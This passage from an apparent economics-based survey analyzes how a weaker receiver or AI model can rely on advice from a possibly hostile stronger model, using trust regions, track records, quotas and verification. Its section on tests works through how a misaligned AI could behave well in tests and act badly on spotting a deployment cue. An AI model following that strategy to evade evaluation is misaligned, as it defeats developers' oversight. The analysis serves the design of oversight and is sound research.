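
4αx² + 4(1 − α)x − 3(1 − α) = 0.

At α = 0.9 the solution is x ≈ 0.24. About 81 percent of the reports below 0.24 come from an honest adviser, whose average belief is 0.12, and 19 percent come from a hostile one, whose average belief is 0.75. The overall average is 0.24, which matches x, as it should.

| α used to set the rule | Trust region | Loss if honest | Loss if hostile | Average loss at that α | True α needed to beat ignoring the advice |
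|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0.5 only | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | – |
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.227 | 0.278 | 0.247 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0.198 | 0.339 | 0.233 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.176 | 0.449 | 0.203 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 0.167 | 0.634 | 0.172 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.167 | 0.750 | 0.167 | 0.86 |

Even if the adviser is 99 percent likely to be honest, the receiver should treat a report of near certainty as 92 percent. If the adviser is 90 percent likely to be honest (α = 0.9), a report can move the receiver from even odds to about 3 to 1 at most. A receiver that must be 95 percent sure before it acts (odds of 19 to 1) would then need independent evidence that multiplies the odds by about 6.

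Limiting the reports in this way matters most when trust is moderate. At α = 0.9, a receiver that believes every report loses 0.225 on average, compared with 0.203 under the optimal rule. At α = 0.8, the average losses are 0.283 and 0.225, so believing every report is worse than ignoring the adviser, while the optimal rule is still better than ignoring it. At α = 0.99, the two rules perform almost equally well.

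Dworczak and Smolin derive the same edges for a doctor who combines an AI's reading of an x-ray with her own examination, and who gains equally from a correct decision whether the patient is sick or healthy. When a correct decision matters more for sick patients, the region shifts upward, so the doctor believes higher reports of illness than before and is more skeptical of low ones. In this example, making a correct decision count ten times as much for a sick patient moves the region at α = 0.9 only to about 0.25 to 0.77.

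### All or nothing when there are two actions

In the accept-or-reject example, the receiver has only two actions and no evidence of its own. Dworczak and Smolin find that, except in knife-edge cases, a receiver that partly trusts the adviser should still either trust every report or ignore them all.

The threshold is easy to derive. A receiver that follows the adviser earns 0.95 per item if the adviser is honest and −0.5 if it is hostile, for an average of 0.95α − 0.5(1 − α). Ignoring the adviser and accepting everything earns 0.45. Following is better when

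1.45α > 0.95, or α > 0.95/1.45 ≈ 0.66.

Bayes' rule also gives a threshold of 0.66 for α, the probability that the adviser is honest. Suppose α is 0.6 and 5 percent of items are faulty. An honest adviser labels the faulty items "faulty", which contributes 0.6 × 0.05 = 3 percent of all items. A hostile adviser puts that label on the good items instead, which contributes 0.4 × 0.95 = 38 percent. An item labelled "faulty" is then only 3/41 = 7.3 percent likely to be faulty, and the receiver should reject it only if that probability is at least 9.1 percent. The probability reaches 9.1 percent when α reaches 0.66.

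A compromise, such as rejecting half of the items labeled faulty, cannot do better. The average payoff is linear in how often the receiver accepts after each message, so the best rule is to always accept or always reject after a given message. As in Fudenberg and Liang's benchmark, the tradeoff is constant. Each point gained with an honest adviser means losing 1.9 points with a hostile one, however much the receiver relies on the adviser. In the squared-error example, the tradeoff worsens as reliance increases. Widening the region from a single point to 0.45–0.55 reduces the error by 0.023 with an honest adviser and increases it by 0.028 with a hostile one. Going from 0.08–0.92 to complete trust reduces the error by less than 0.001 with an honest adviser and increases it by 0.116 with a hostile one. A compromise makes sense only when the tradeoff worsens in this way.

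In general, let G be what the receiver gains by accepting the items that an honest adviser would approve, and L the loss that it avoids by rejecting the others, both averaged over all items. The receiver should trust the adviser when α is above the larger of G and L divided by their sum. In the example G is 0.95 and L is 0.5. The threshold falls to one half when G and L are equal, and it rises as the decision becomes more lopsided:

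- If only 1 percent of the work is faulty, L falls to 0.1 and the threshold rises to 0.91. Accepting is such a good bet that the receiver should heed warnings only from an adviser it strongly trusts.
- If 5 percent of the work is faulty and each fault costs 1,000 instead of 10, L rises to 50. The receiver should then reject by default, and the adviser must be more than 98 percent likely to be honest before its approval can change that.

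A receiver with α = 0.8 should therefore use the same adviser on work with a 5 percent fault rate and ignore it on work with a 1 percent fault rate. Fudenberg and Liang reach a similar conclusion for patient groups, in a model where the designer also limits what data the AI sees. A cautious designer relies on the AI only in groups where treating and not treating have almost the same expected value. A less cautious designer also relies on it in groups where the choice is clearer.

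Because the score is an average, a rule can score well and still allow great harm. At α = 0.7, the receiver should follow the adviser, and it will earn 0.515 per item on average. But there is a 30 percent chance that the adviser is hostile, and then the receiver accepts every faulty item. This rule would not suit a receiver whose main goal is to keep faults out.

### How little honesty is enough

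Dworczak and Smolin also ask how likely honesty must be before an adviser is any use, a threshold they call "minimal viable alignment." It is exactly one half with two states, but with N states it ranges from 1/N to one half, depending on the adviser's evidence.

Advice can help even when the adviser is probably hostile. Suppose one of K files contains a fault, each file is equally likely to be the faulty one, and the adviser knows which it is. The receiver can inspect one file and earns 1 if it finds the fault. If it chooses for itself, it succeeds with probability 1/K. If it inspects the file the adviser names, it succeeds with probability at least α, the probability that the adviser is honest, because an honest adviser names the right file. With ten files and α = 0.2, following the advice raises the success rate from 10 percent to at least 20 percent, even though the adviser has an 80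 percent chance of being hostile.

Below 1/K, a hostile adviser can cancel the honest signal completely. It names the right file with probability

ρ = (1/K − α)/(1 − α)

and otherwise picks one of the wrong files at random. The adviser, whichever type it is, then names the right file with total probability α + (1 − α)ρ = 1/K, the same as chance. With ten files and α = 0.05, ρ is about 5.3 percent. Once the receiver hears a name, every file is still 10 percent likely to contain the fault, so it has learned nothing. Above 1/K the formula gives a negative ρ. Even a hostile adviser that never names the right file cannot cancel the signal, because honest reports alone point to that file more often than chance would.

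With two files, a lie can only name the one wrong file, so if the adviser is equally likely to be honest or hostile, a hostile adviser can make the answer uninformative by always lying. With ten files, its lies must be spread over nine wrong ones, while honest answers all name the right one, so the answer still carries information. This suggests asking an adviser that may be hostile to choose among many possibilities rather than answer yes or no.

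The low threshold depends on the decision, though. If the receiver has only two actions and no evidence of its own, α must exceed one half however many states there are. The low threshold also fails when mistakes are harmful. Suppose the receiver may delete one file or leave them all alone, and it gains 1 for deleting the faulty file and loses 1 for deleting any other. It should delete a file only if that file is more than 50 percent likely to be faulty, so an adviser with α = 0.2 is useless to it.

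The threshold also depends on the adviser's evidence. Dworczak and Smolin give an example with any number of states in which the adviser's possible beliefs are arranged symmetrically around a center, like points in a ball. A hostile adviser can then cancel each belief using its exact opposite, and the threshold is again one half.

### What the receiver has to know

In this model, the receiver must know other things instead of the bias b, and α is the hardest of them to obtain. The theory gives no way to estimate α for a given strong model, or to decide whether a record of good advice should raise it.

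For any fixed rule, the receiver's average loss varies linearly with the true α between the values in the table's "honest" and "hostile" columns. This determines how far off the receiver's estimate of α can be before using the advice is worse than ignoring it. A rule set for α = 0.9 still beats ignoring the adviser as long as the true value is above 0.73. If the true value were 0.6, the receiver would lose 0.285 per decision instead of the 0.203 it expected, and would have done better ignoring the adviser.

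The guarantee still holds if the receiver uses a lower bound on α instead of a best guess. Under any of these rules, an honest adviser leaves the receiver at least as well off as a hostile one, so the receiver is no worse off if the true α is above the bound. But the receiver makes less use of good advice. If nobody can defend even a lower bound, the developer can still compare the "honest" and "hostile" columns without α and decide how much loss in one to accept for a gain in the other. It can use Fudenberg and Liang's frontier to make that choice.

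Uncertainty about α does not change the best rule for a single decision, because the score depends only on the average of the possible values. It matters more over many decisions. If α = 0.9 is a developer's confidence that one model is honest, there is a 10 percent chance that the adviser is dishonest in every case, rather than in one case out of ten, and that risk does not average out over a thousand questions.

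The receiver must also know what an honest adviser's reports would look like. In the squared-error example, extreme reports are suspect partly because honest advisers rarely have extreme beliefs. If an honest adviser always knew the answer, it would report only 0 or 1, and the receiver should treat those reports as probabilities of 1 − α and α. At α = 0.99, the region would run from 0.01 to 0.99, much wider than 0.08 to 0.92. So a receiver that underestimates how much a strong model knows will discount its most valuable reports too heavily.

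Mistakes of this kind can add fairly little to the receiver's loss. Suppose α = 0.9 and the receiver uses the region for an all-knowing adviser, 0.1 to 0.9, when the adviser's beliefs are spread evenly. The receiver's average loss is then 0.212, compared with 0.203 under the right rule and 0.25 without advice.

The receiver also needs honest reports to be accurate, and errors do more harm in the two-action case. The adviser in the first example flags 80 percent of faulty items and 10 percent of good ones. If this is the best an honest adviser can do, following it earns 0.755, and a hostile adviser with the same evidence can push the receiver down to −0.305. The threshold for trusting the adviser is then 0.71, instead of 0.66 for an infallible one. A receiver with α = 0.7 that mistook the adviser for infallible would follow it and earn 0.437, slightly less than by ignoring it. In the squared-error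 example, the trust region limits overconfident reports only at the extremes. Inside the region, the receiver adopts an honest adviser's errors in full.

A well-meaning adviser may also fail to report the literal truth. *Fake reviews and naive consumers* (Knapp, 2026) finds, in a model of online reviews, that real reviewers who write strategically are not always truthful. A strong model that overstates risks because it wants its user to be careful would be well-meaning, but not "honest" in the sense that α measures.

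### When the dishonest adviser has an agenda

Most earlier models of this kind give the dishonest adviser a fixed aim instead of malice. In *Fake Reviews* (Glazer, Herrera and Perry, 2020), a review is honest with probability q and otherwise comes from a faker who wants readers to think well of the product, whatever its quality. If the faker always gave the highest rating, readers would stop believing that rating. So the faker spreads reviews over a range of favorable messages, using the most glowing ones most often, until readers draw the same conclusion from every message in the range.

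Only favorable reports lose credibility, because the faker never sends unfavorable ones. In Glazer and colleagues' main example, an honest reviewer's belief is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, as in the squared-error case. With q = 3/4 and even prior odds, readers treat every report above 2/3 as 2/3 and believe lower reports. Against a hostile adviser with α = 3/4, the receiver could take only reports between 0.36 and 0.64 at face value.

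A receiver also learns something whenever q is above zero, even if it is below one half. In the accept-or-reject example, suppose the adviser is honest with probability 0.1 and otherwise calls everything good. Every item it calls faulty is faulty, so a receiver that rejects those items earns 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.50. Following this adviser can't make the receiver worse off, whereas a possibly hostile adviser must be at least 66 percent likely to be honest before following it helps.

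Glazer and colleagues also consider a platform that deletes or merges extreme reviews before readers see them. They prove that the platform cannot do better than passing on every review unchanged, because fakers adapt to the filter and the filter makes honest reviews less informative. If the same holds for a developer screening a strong model's reports, it is best to let the receiver decide how much to trust them.

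These results assume that the faker has not seen the evidence. Glazer and colleagues note that a faker who had seen it could also cancel out the honest reviews by sending the reports an honest reviewer would send if the opposite were true. Once readers regard all reviews as uninformative, the faker has no reason to change strategy. A strong model would normally have seen the evidence, so the guarantee that the receiver always learns something is weaker for AI advice than for hotel reviews.

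The receiver may also not know the direction of the adviser's agenda. Alonso and Padró i Miquel (2025), in *Competitive Capture of Public Opinion*, study news that may be honest or may come from either of two interested parties with opposite aims. Citizens take moderate messages at face value and treat any message beyond an upper or lower limit as if it were at that limit, as in a trust region. Each party makes a different set of informative messages suspect, so their effects do not cancel out. If the chance of an honest report is again 3/4 and the two manipulators are equally likely, the region in the squared-error example runs from 0.27 to 0.73. This region is wider than the one for a hostile adviser because a party with a fixed agenda pushes the same way whatever the truth is, so it is sometimes right by accident.

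A developer who knows which direction a strong model would lean if it were dishonest can therefore believe more of what it reports, including everything it reports against that direction. That knowledge has to be reliable, because a misaligned model might usually try to get its work approved but try to get one particular good piece rejected. The guarantee for a hostile adviser still holds in that case, unlike the one for an adviser with a fixed agenda.

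An adviser with an agenda may also control what the honest channel reports. In an example from *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022), a head of state wants a firm to invest and commissions a report from the central bank. She chooses in advance how the report will depend on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. With some probability the bank delivers the report as designed, and otherwise she replaces it with any message she likes.

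If the bank is completely reliable, the leader designs a vague report that raises investment, and the firm earns an average profit of 1/4, the same as with no report. If the bank is reliable only two-thirds of the time, a vague report no longer persuades the firm to make a large investment, so the leader does best to commission one that reveals the state of the economy exactly, and the firm's profit rises to 1/3. Below two-thirds, even a fully revealing report cannot persuade the firm to invest more, so the leader does best to communicate nothing, and the firm again earns 1/4. Making a channel harder to tamper with can therefore leave the receiver worse off if the adviser decides what the channel will carry.

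## Does a record of good advice make the next piece of advice safe?

Suppose a strong model has given a weak one a hundred pieces of advice, and all of them turned out to be right. It seems natural to raise α, the probability that the adviser is honest. By Bayes' rule,

odds of honesty after the record = odds before × (chance that an honest adviser produces this record) / (chance that a dishonest one does).

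A clean record may show that an adviser is competent, but how strongly it supports honesty depends on how often a dishonest adviser would have lied in the same cases. If a dishonest adviser would have lied in half of them, a clean record nearly proves honesty. If it would have lied in 1 percent, a hundred correct answers multiply the odds of honesty by only 1/0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, which raises α, the probability that the adviser is honest, from 0.90 to 0.96. If it would have told the truth every time, the odds don't change and α stays at 0.90.

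### Building credibility and spending it

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied advisers with uncertain motives who earn trust by being consistently accurate. A hostile adviser may therefore give good advice for a while and exploit its reputation later.

Adding a second item to the accept-or-reject example shows this. The adviser is honest with probability 0.9 and otherwise an enemy. After it advises on the first item, the receiver learns whether that item was faulty. The same adviser then advises on a second item, for which every gain and loss is S times as large. The receiver follows the advice as long as α is above 0.66, the threshold for a single decision.

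The enemy lies about the second item because it no longer has a reason to protect its reputation. A receiver that still trusts it earns −0.5S on average, while one that has caught it lying ignores it and earns 0.45S. A clean record is therefore worth 0.95S to the enemy. To get one, it must tell the truth about the first item and give up the damage a lie would do, which is 1 if the item is good and 10 if it is faulty.

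| Stakes of the second item | Enemy's advice on the first item | α after a correct approval | α after a correct warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| S below 1.05 | always false | 1 | 1 |
| S between 1.05 and 10.5 | "good" every time | 0.9 | 1 |
| S above 10.5 | always true | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When S is between 1.05 and 10.5, a correct warning about faulty work is evidence of honesty, but a correct approval is not, and approvals make up 95 percent of an honest adviser's reports. When S is above 10.5, neither is evidence of honesty. At S = 20, the receiver should still follow the advice on the second item, which earns it 16.1 on average instead of 9, but only because α was already 0.9 at the start.

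If α starts at 0.6, the receiver won't follow the second piece of advice unless α first rises to the threshold of 0.66, where following that advice is worth no more than ignoring it. If an enemy always told the truth about the first item, a clean record would leave α at 0.6 and the enemy would gain nothing. If it always lied, a clean record would prove honesty, so the enemy would do better by telling the truth. At S = 20, the enemy therefore tells the truth about the first item roughly 79 percent of the time, and a clean record raises α to exactly 0.66.

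A longer trial can help, because being useful works against a true enemy's goal. Each time it tells the truth about a small item to earn trust, the receiver gets 0.95 instead of 0.45. Suppose an enemy is waiting for an item with S = 20 and comes across a faulty small item. It will tell the truth only if at most 18 more small items come before the large one, since 0.95 × 20 − 18 × 0.5 = 10. If there are more, it will do the damage now and expose itself. But a strong model whose hidden goal concerns only the large task loses nothing by being useful on small ones, so it can stay useful through a trial of any length.

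Starting with low stakes is a common precaution. In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) find that stakes rise over time when the potential conflict of interest is large, although in their model the receiver is the one with private information about the conflict. In the two-item example, starting small exposes an enemy only if the next increase in stakes is modest.

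### Honest advisers also protect their reputations

Sobel assumed that an honest adviser always tells the truth. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) drops this assumption. In its model, a good adviser shares the receiver's aims, while a biased one always pushes in the same known direction. Both have imperfect evidence, and both want the receiver to listen to them next time.

A biased adviser that wants all work approved approves more often than a good adviser would, so any approval makes the receiver less sure that the adviser is good, even if the approval turns out to be right. For example, suppose half of the work is good, the adviser's evidence is right 75 percent of the time, and the biased adviser approves everything. If the receiver starts 90 percent sure that the adviser is good, a correct approval lowers this to 87 percent and a mistaken one to 69 percent. A warning raises it to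 100 percent, whether or not the work was faulty.

A good adviser that wants to influence later decisions therefore has a reason to call good work faulty. But if good advisers issue false warnings, their warnings carry less information, and the biased adviser has less to gain from approving. Morris proves that if later decisions matter enough, these incentives leave the first round of advice with no information.

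Keeping a record still has benefits, because a biased adviser may behave better while it protects its reputation, and the receiver may learn which kind of adviser it has. Morris finds that these benefits come without the distortion when the first decision matters more to the receiver than the second. The distortion also need not arise if the adviser can later prove what evidence it had, or if the bad adviser is an outright enemy, since telling the truth then doesn't make a good adviser look bad. A developer can therefore make honest reporting easier by logging the evidence the strong model had. It should probably also train the model to value accurate reports for their own sake, not only to value being believed.

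*Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) studies an adviser that gives repeated advice about one fixed fact while gathering evidence. The adviser may be unbiased or may favor either answer. Never changing its advice suggests bias, but revising it suggests that the adviser knew little to begin with.

In the model's basic equilibrium, a biased adviser repeats its favorite answer forever, so a revision proves that the adviser is unbiased. It also shows that the evidence is nearly balanced. If evidence arrives one piece at a time and each piece is right 60 percent of the time, the new answer is at most 60 percent likely to be right. A receiver with no other information should still follow it. In experiments, however, people in that position followed the advice only about 75 percent of the time, and less often after a revision or a long run of identical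 advice. They followed automated advisers more often. Marking down every revision discourages honest correction, and the theory doesn't support the practice when the adviser is the only source.

### Holding the adviser to known frequencies

The receiver can also judge many reports together. Suppose the strong model, which is biased toward slightly larger computing budgets, must request budgets for many jobs at once, and its requests must be spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the real needs are. It can overstate one job's needs only by understating another's. With squared losses, it does best to rank the jobs honestly, however large its bias b. As the number of jobs grows, the receiver's loss shrinks toward zero, even for biases above 1/4, where advice about a single job would be worthless.

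*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) developed this idea for group decisions. In one example, voters care strongly about half the issues and weakly about the rest. In a single vote, everyone would claim to care strongly. If they vote on many issues and can make that claim on only half of them, they do best to save it for the issues they care strongly about.

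Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that such budgets can bring outcomes close to those of a chosen rule if the rule is efficient, meaning no other rule makes someone better off on average without making someone else worse off. Their main setting also assumes that each person's payoff depends only on their own preferences. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a bound in the 2007 paper, but the share of forced lies still approaches zero as the number of decisions grows.

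Advice doesn't fit that last assumption, because the receiver's payoff depends on facts only the adviser knows. The adviser must also have no reason to swap reports between cases. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) call a disclosure policy credible if the adviser cannot profit from tampering with its messages without changing how often it sends each one. The adviser that wants larger budgets meets this condition, but an enemy does not.

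Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are faulty and the adviser must flag exactly 50. A hostile adviser can flag 50 good items. The receiver then accepts 900 good items and all 50 faulty ones, and earns (900 − 500)/1,000 = 0.40 per item, less than the 0.45 it would earn by ignoring the advice.

Even so, the quota greatly limits the damage, since following an enemy without one leaves the receiver with −0.5. Honest advice still earns 0.95, so the quota lowers the α at which the receiver should follow the adviser from 0.66 to 1/11, or about 0.09. If the number of faulty items varies by chance around 50, an honest adviser must sometimes mislabel a few. These errors lower the receiver's payoff by about 0.03 per item on average and raise the threshold to about 0.10. The quota works only if the receiver knows the true fault rate and the adviser can't change it. It also protects poorly when one fault matters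 far more than the rest, because an enemy can hide that fault and flag a good item instead.

An adviser that wants every item accepted doesn't care which 50 items it flags, so it loses nothing by being honest. But if the items arrive one at a time, it prefers to get its acceptances early. Margaria and Smolin (2017), in *Dynamic Communication with Biased Senders*, point out that such an adviser would send favorable reports first, whatever the facts, so a frequency test would fail.

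The receiver can instead keep track of the adviser's payoff. It follows the reports for a while, then ignores them for as long as it takes to bring the adviser's total payoff back to a fixed target. For example, if the adviser wants items accepted and too many already have been, the receiver might reject some without reading the advice. No report can change the adviser's total, so the adviser has no reason to lie. Margaria and Smolin prove that with enough patience, the receiver can make fully informed decisions almost all the time without ever checking a report. This works only if the adviser's payoff depends on the receiver's actions alone and the receiver knows that payoff.

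*Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* shows that long interaction partly restores the adviser's power to commit when the receiver cannot check reports against outcomes. An adviser whose payoff doesn't depend on the facts can then do as well as the prosecutor who designs the investigation, and the receiver, like the judge, may gain nothing. A receiver should therefore base its quota on the known fault rate, not on the adviser's usual approval rate, which the adviser chooses.

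### Tests that look like real tasks

A misaligned AI that waits for high stakes before acting badly has to know when the stakes are high. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) study what happens when it doesn't know. In their model, a developer tests an AI on copies of a real task and then decides whether to deploy it. A misaligned AI gains R if it acts badly in deployment, loses 1 if it acts well there, and gets 0 if the developer doesn't deploy it. Its actions in tests have no direct effect on its payoff.

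If a misaligned AI can recognize tests, it will behave well until deployment, so the tests are worthless. Keeping the number of tests secret isn't enough if the AI remembers earlier rounds and the developer cannot commit to a testing plan. At the last possible round, the AI knows it is in deployment and acts badly. Chen and colleagues prove that under these conditions, a clean record does not change the probability that the AI is misaligned.

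The result changes if the AI also forgets every earlier round and cannot tell tests from deployment. It must then act well with the same probability p each time. If the developer deploys it only after N clean tests, its expected payoff is

pᴺ × [(1 − p)R − p],

and the best choice is p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1). An AI that always acted badly would never reach deployment, and one that always acted well would gain nothing from getting there. Suppose R is 9 and the AI has a 90 percent chance of being aligned.

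| Clean tests required | p | Chance that a misaligned AI passes | Chance of alignment after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 45% | 95.2% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 13% | 98.5% |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.2% | 99.98% |

Forgetting is fairly easy to arrange for an AI, because a developer can run many copies of a model from the same starting point. Making tests and real tasks look alike is harder. Chen and colleagues show that, with enough tests, the developer can catch almost every misaligned AI even if the AI gets clues about whether it is in a test or in deployment. For this to work, every clue it could see in deployment must have at least some minimum chance of appearing in each test.

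The number of tests needed can become very large, however. Suppose a sign is always present in deployment but appears in only 1 percent of tests. The misaligned AI's best strategy is to act badly whenever it sees the sign and well otherwise. It then passes 50 tests 61 percent of the time, and a clean record raises the probability of alignment only from 90 to 94 percent. It would take about 5,000 tests to give as much assurance as 50 gave without the sign. If the sign never appears in tests, no number of them will help.

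A model's average accuracy at spotting tests is therefore the wrong measure, because a model might guess badly about most tests and still know one reliable sign of real deployment. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) likewise notes that this kind of testing depends on the AI being unable to tell a simulation from the real world. Chen and colleagues call their assumption strong and doubt it would hold for valuable work that involves long-term planning. They also assume that the developer can judge perfectly whether the AI acted well in a test. A weak receiver could come closer to perfect judgment by using tasks whose answers it already knows, but those tasks would also have to look like the ones it cannot solve.

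### What a long relationship cannot do

When a receiver and adviser expect to deal with each other for a long time, the receiver can threaten to ignore the adviser forever if it lies. In standard repeated-game theory, this threat can be enough to make a patient adviser tell the truth while the receiver always takes the action that is best for itself. Kivinen and Kuzmics object that the threat isn't credible if carrying it out would hurt both sides, because after a lie both would prefer to forget the threat and start again. A developer that catches its most capable model in a lie, and has nothing to replace it with, might well be tempted to do the same.

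Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that if the two sides can renegotiate in this way, the receiver can't get close to its best possible payoff. It has to give the adviser something in return for the truth. In the computing-budget example, that could mean granting slightly more than each job needs. The resulting loss may be small. At b = 0.04, a compromise that still favors the receiver adds less than 0.02 to each grant and leaves a loss below 0.0004, compared with 0.0132 under the best one-time advice.

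A long series of reports may also leave the receiver unsure about a single fact. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) studies an adviser that repeatedly receives evidence about whether a state is 0 or 1, where each piece is right 75 percent of the time. An honest adviser passes on what it sees, while an enemy reverses every report. If 75 percent of the reports are 1, then either the state is 1 and the adviser is honest, or the state is 0 and the adviser is an enemy, and more reports cannot help the receiver tell which.

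If both states were equally likely at the start and α is 0.9, the receiver ends up 90 percent sure that the state is 1, however many reports it reads. More reports remove the noise in the adviser's evidence but not the doubt about its honesty. An adviser that always wants the receiver to believe 1 can create similar doubt by reporting 1 at random 75 percent of the time. Cheng and Hsiaw show that when the adviser may be either of two types, the receiver can be sure of learning the truth from messages alone only if both types want it to act correctly. If the receiver could check one report for itself, it would expose an adviser that reversed everything, unless the adviser knew which report would be checked.

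## What is it worth to be able to check some of the claims?

A receiver that deals with an adviser only once has no track record to judge it by, but it may be able to check a claim before acting. It might run a test, look at a log or ask a second adviser. Checks catch some errors and also change what the adviser gains by lying, and this second effect can matter more.

### When the adviser can prove what it knows

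Suppose the receiver can verify any statement effortlessly, so the adviser cannot lie. The adviser can still stay silent or speak vaguely. In the computing-budget example, suppose the strong model always seeks the largest possible grant, and the weak model grants its estimate of what the job needs.

If the weak model learned nothing from silence, it would grant a silent strong model 0.5. A strong model whose job needs more than 0.5 would then prove the need. Only strong models whose jobs need less than 0.5 would stay silent, and those jobs need 0.25 on average, so the weak model should lower its grant for silence to 0.25. But then strong models whose jobs need more than 0.25 would also prove their need, the grant for silence would fall to 0.125, and so on until the weak model takes silence to mean that the job needs nothing. Economists call this unraveling, and Titova and Zhang (2025), in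 *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, trace it to papers that Grossman and Milgrom published in 1981.

The receiver can get the adviser to disclose more by assuming the worst about anything the adviser leaves out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) applies the same rule to vague statements. If the adviser says only that a job needs between 0.3 and 0.6, the receiver should act as if it needs 0.3. An adviser whose job needs more then has a reason to say so.

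Unraveling requires the receiver to respond more favorably each time the news improves, so it can fail when the receiver only accepts or rejects, as Titova and Zhang point out. In the accept-or-reject example, 5 percent of the work is faulty and the receiver accepts by default. An adviser that wants acceptance can say nothing about any item, and the receiver earns 0.45 even though the adviser could have proved everything. In another equilibrium, the receiver rejects anything unproven. The adviser then proves all the good work, so silence does indicate a fault, and the receiver earns 0.95. A developer can steer toward this better equilibrium by setting the weak model to reject unproven work from the start.

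If 20 percent of the work is faulty, the receiver no longer accepts work when the adviser stays silent. The adviser therefore has to prove that the good work is good, and the receiver earns 0.80. The same receiver earned nothing when the adviser could commit to a reporting policy it chose itself.

Demanding proof is costly when an honest adviser sometimes has none. Dye made this point in 1985, and Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, cite him for the observation that silence then becomes ambiguous. Suppose the strong model can prove a job's need with probability q and otherwise has nothing to show. If it has proof of a low need, it can now hide among the advisers without proof. It does so below a cutoff x, which must equal the average need behind silence:

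x = [(1 − q)/2 + qx²/2] / [(1 − q) + qx], which gives x = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

At q = 0.8, the adviser conceals every need below 0.31. Even at q = 0.99, it conceals every need below 0.09, so a small chance of an innocent explanation lets it hide a fair amount of bad news.

In the accept-or-reject example with 5 percent faults, suppose that proof exists for 90 percent of the good work. Unproven work is then faulty with probability 0.05/0.145, or about 34 percent, so the receiver should reject it. The receiver then earns 0.855 instead of 0.95 because it turns away good work that nobody could prove. If proof exists for less than about 47 percent of the good work, the receiver does better to accept unproven work too, and the proofs add nothing to its earnings. An enemy can also defeat a demand for proof by withholding every proof, which leaves the receiver with zero.

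### When the receiver can check only one fact

A receiver can usually check some claims but not all. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a speaker who knows two facts and a listener who can check only one. The speaker always wants the listener to accept. In the paper's leading example, each fact is a score drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the listener should accept only if the two scores add up to at least 1.

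A listener who ignores the speaker can check one score and accept if it is at least 1/2, which is wrong a quarter of the time. The listener does better by asking the speaker to point to a score of at least 2/3, checking that score, and accepting if the claim is true. This lowers the error to 1/6, which is the sum of three cases with probability 1/18 each. In one case, both scores are below 2/3 but their sum is high enough. In the other two, one score is above 2/3 but the other is too low for the sum to be high enough.

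No rule does better, and the proof uses three possible speakers who all claim to have scores i and j. One is telling the truth and has a justified request. Another has i but a second score that is too low, and the third has j but a first score that is too low. If the listener rejects the claim, it wrongly refuses the justified speaker. If it checks the first score and accepts, it wrongly accepts the speaker with the low second score, and if it checks the second score and accepts, it wrongly accepts the one with the low first score. The three error probabilities therefore add up to at least 1, however the listener randomizes. Glazer and Rubinstein divide the square of possible scores into such triples and find that the total error cannot fall below 1/6.

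The threshold depends on how bad each error is. If a wrong acceptance is ten times as bad as a wrong rejection, as in the accept-or-reject example, the best threshold of this kind rises from 2/3 to 11/12.

A threshold doesn't help when a single fact is uninformative by itself. In another of the paper's examples, a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one of them. The judge should ask the lawyer to state what each witness said, then check one statement chosen by coin toss. If the witnesses do disagree, the lawyer can always pass by telling the truth. If they agree, the lawyer must misstate at least one testimony and will get away with it at most half the time. This works only if the lawyer makes both statements before learning which one the judge will check.

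Glazer and Rubinstein prove that when each fact has finitely many possible values, the listener has a best rule that uses at most one toss of a fair coin. Depending on what the speaker claims, the listener rejects the claim, checks one particular fact, tosses the coin to choose which fact to check, or tosses the coin to choose between rejecting and checking. The best rule's chance of error is at most 1/3. The listener doesn't have to commit to the rule, because there is an equilibrium in which the speaker's claims make following it the listener's best response.

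Tossing a coin to choose what to check also protects against a strong model that decides where the faults go. Suppose each faulty item in the accept-or-reject example has its fault in one of two parts, and the weak model can check one part for free. Checking a random part catches half the faults and raises earnings from 0.45 to 0.95 − 10 × 0.025 = 0.70. If the weak model always checked the first part, a strong model that wrote the code could put every fault in the second part, where the check would miss it.

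*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) tested how people play such a game. A sender saw two cards numbered from 1 to 9 and reported both values. The receiver turned over one card and then accepted or rejected the hand. The receiver earned a point for accepting a hand that added up to at least 11 or rejecting a lower one. The sender earned a point whenever the receiver accepted.

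The senders reported only 19 percent of bad hands truthfully. Many held one high card, reported it honestly and inflated the other. Of the simple rules that Burdea and colleagues compared, the best was to check the higher claim and accept the hand only if that claim was true and at least 7, and the two claims totaled at least 11. This rule would have earned receivers 0.848 points per round, just short of the 0.853 from the best possible response. Even against senders who responded to it perfectly, it would earn them about 0.81. The receivers actually earned 0.782, partly because they checked the higher claim only 65 percent of the time. Rejecting every hand would have earned them 0.562.

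In another version of the experiment, the sender chose which card to show. Receivers earned 0.767, not significantly different from the other version, and in theory a receiver earns the same in its best equilibrium in both. A weak model can therefore let a strong one choose the evidence, as long as it sets a high standard for that evidence and isn't persuaded by what it hasn't seen.

### When lies are detectable or costly

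A receiver may also have a detector for signs of lying. Even if the detector flags some lies and never flags a true statement, it isn't guaranteed to help, because an adviser can respond to a better detector by lying more often.

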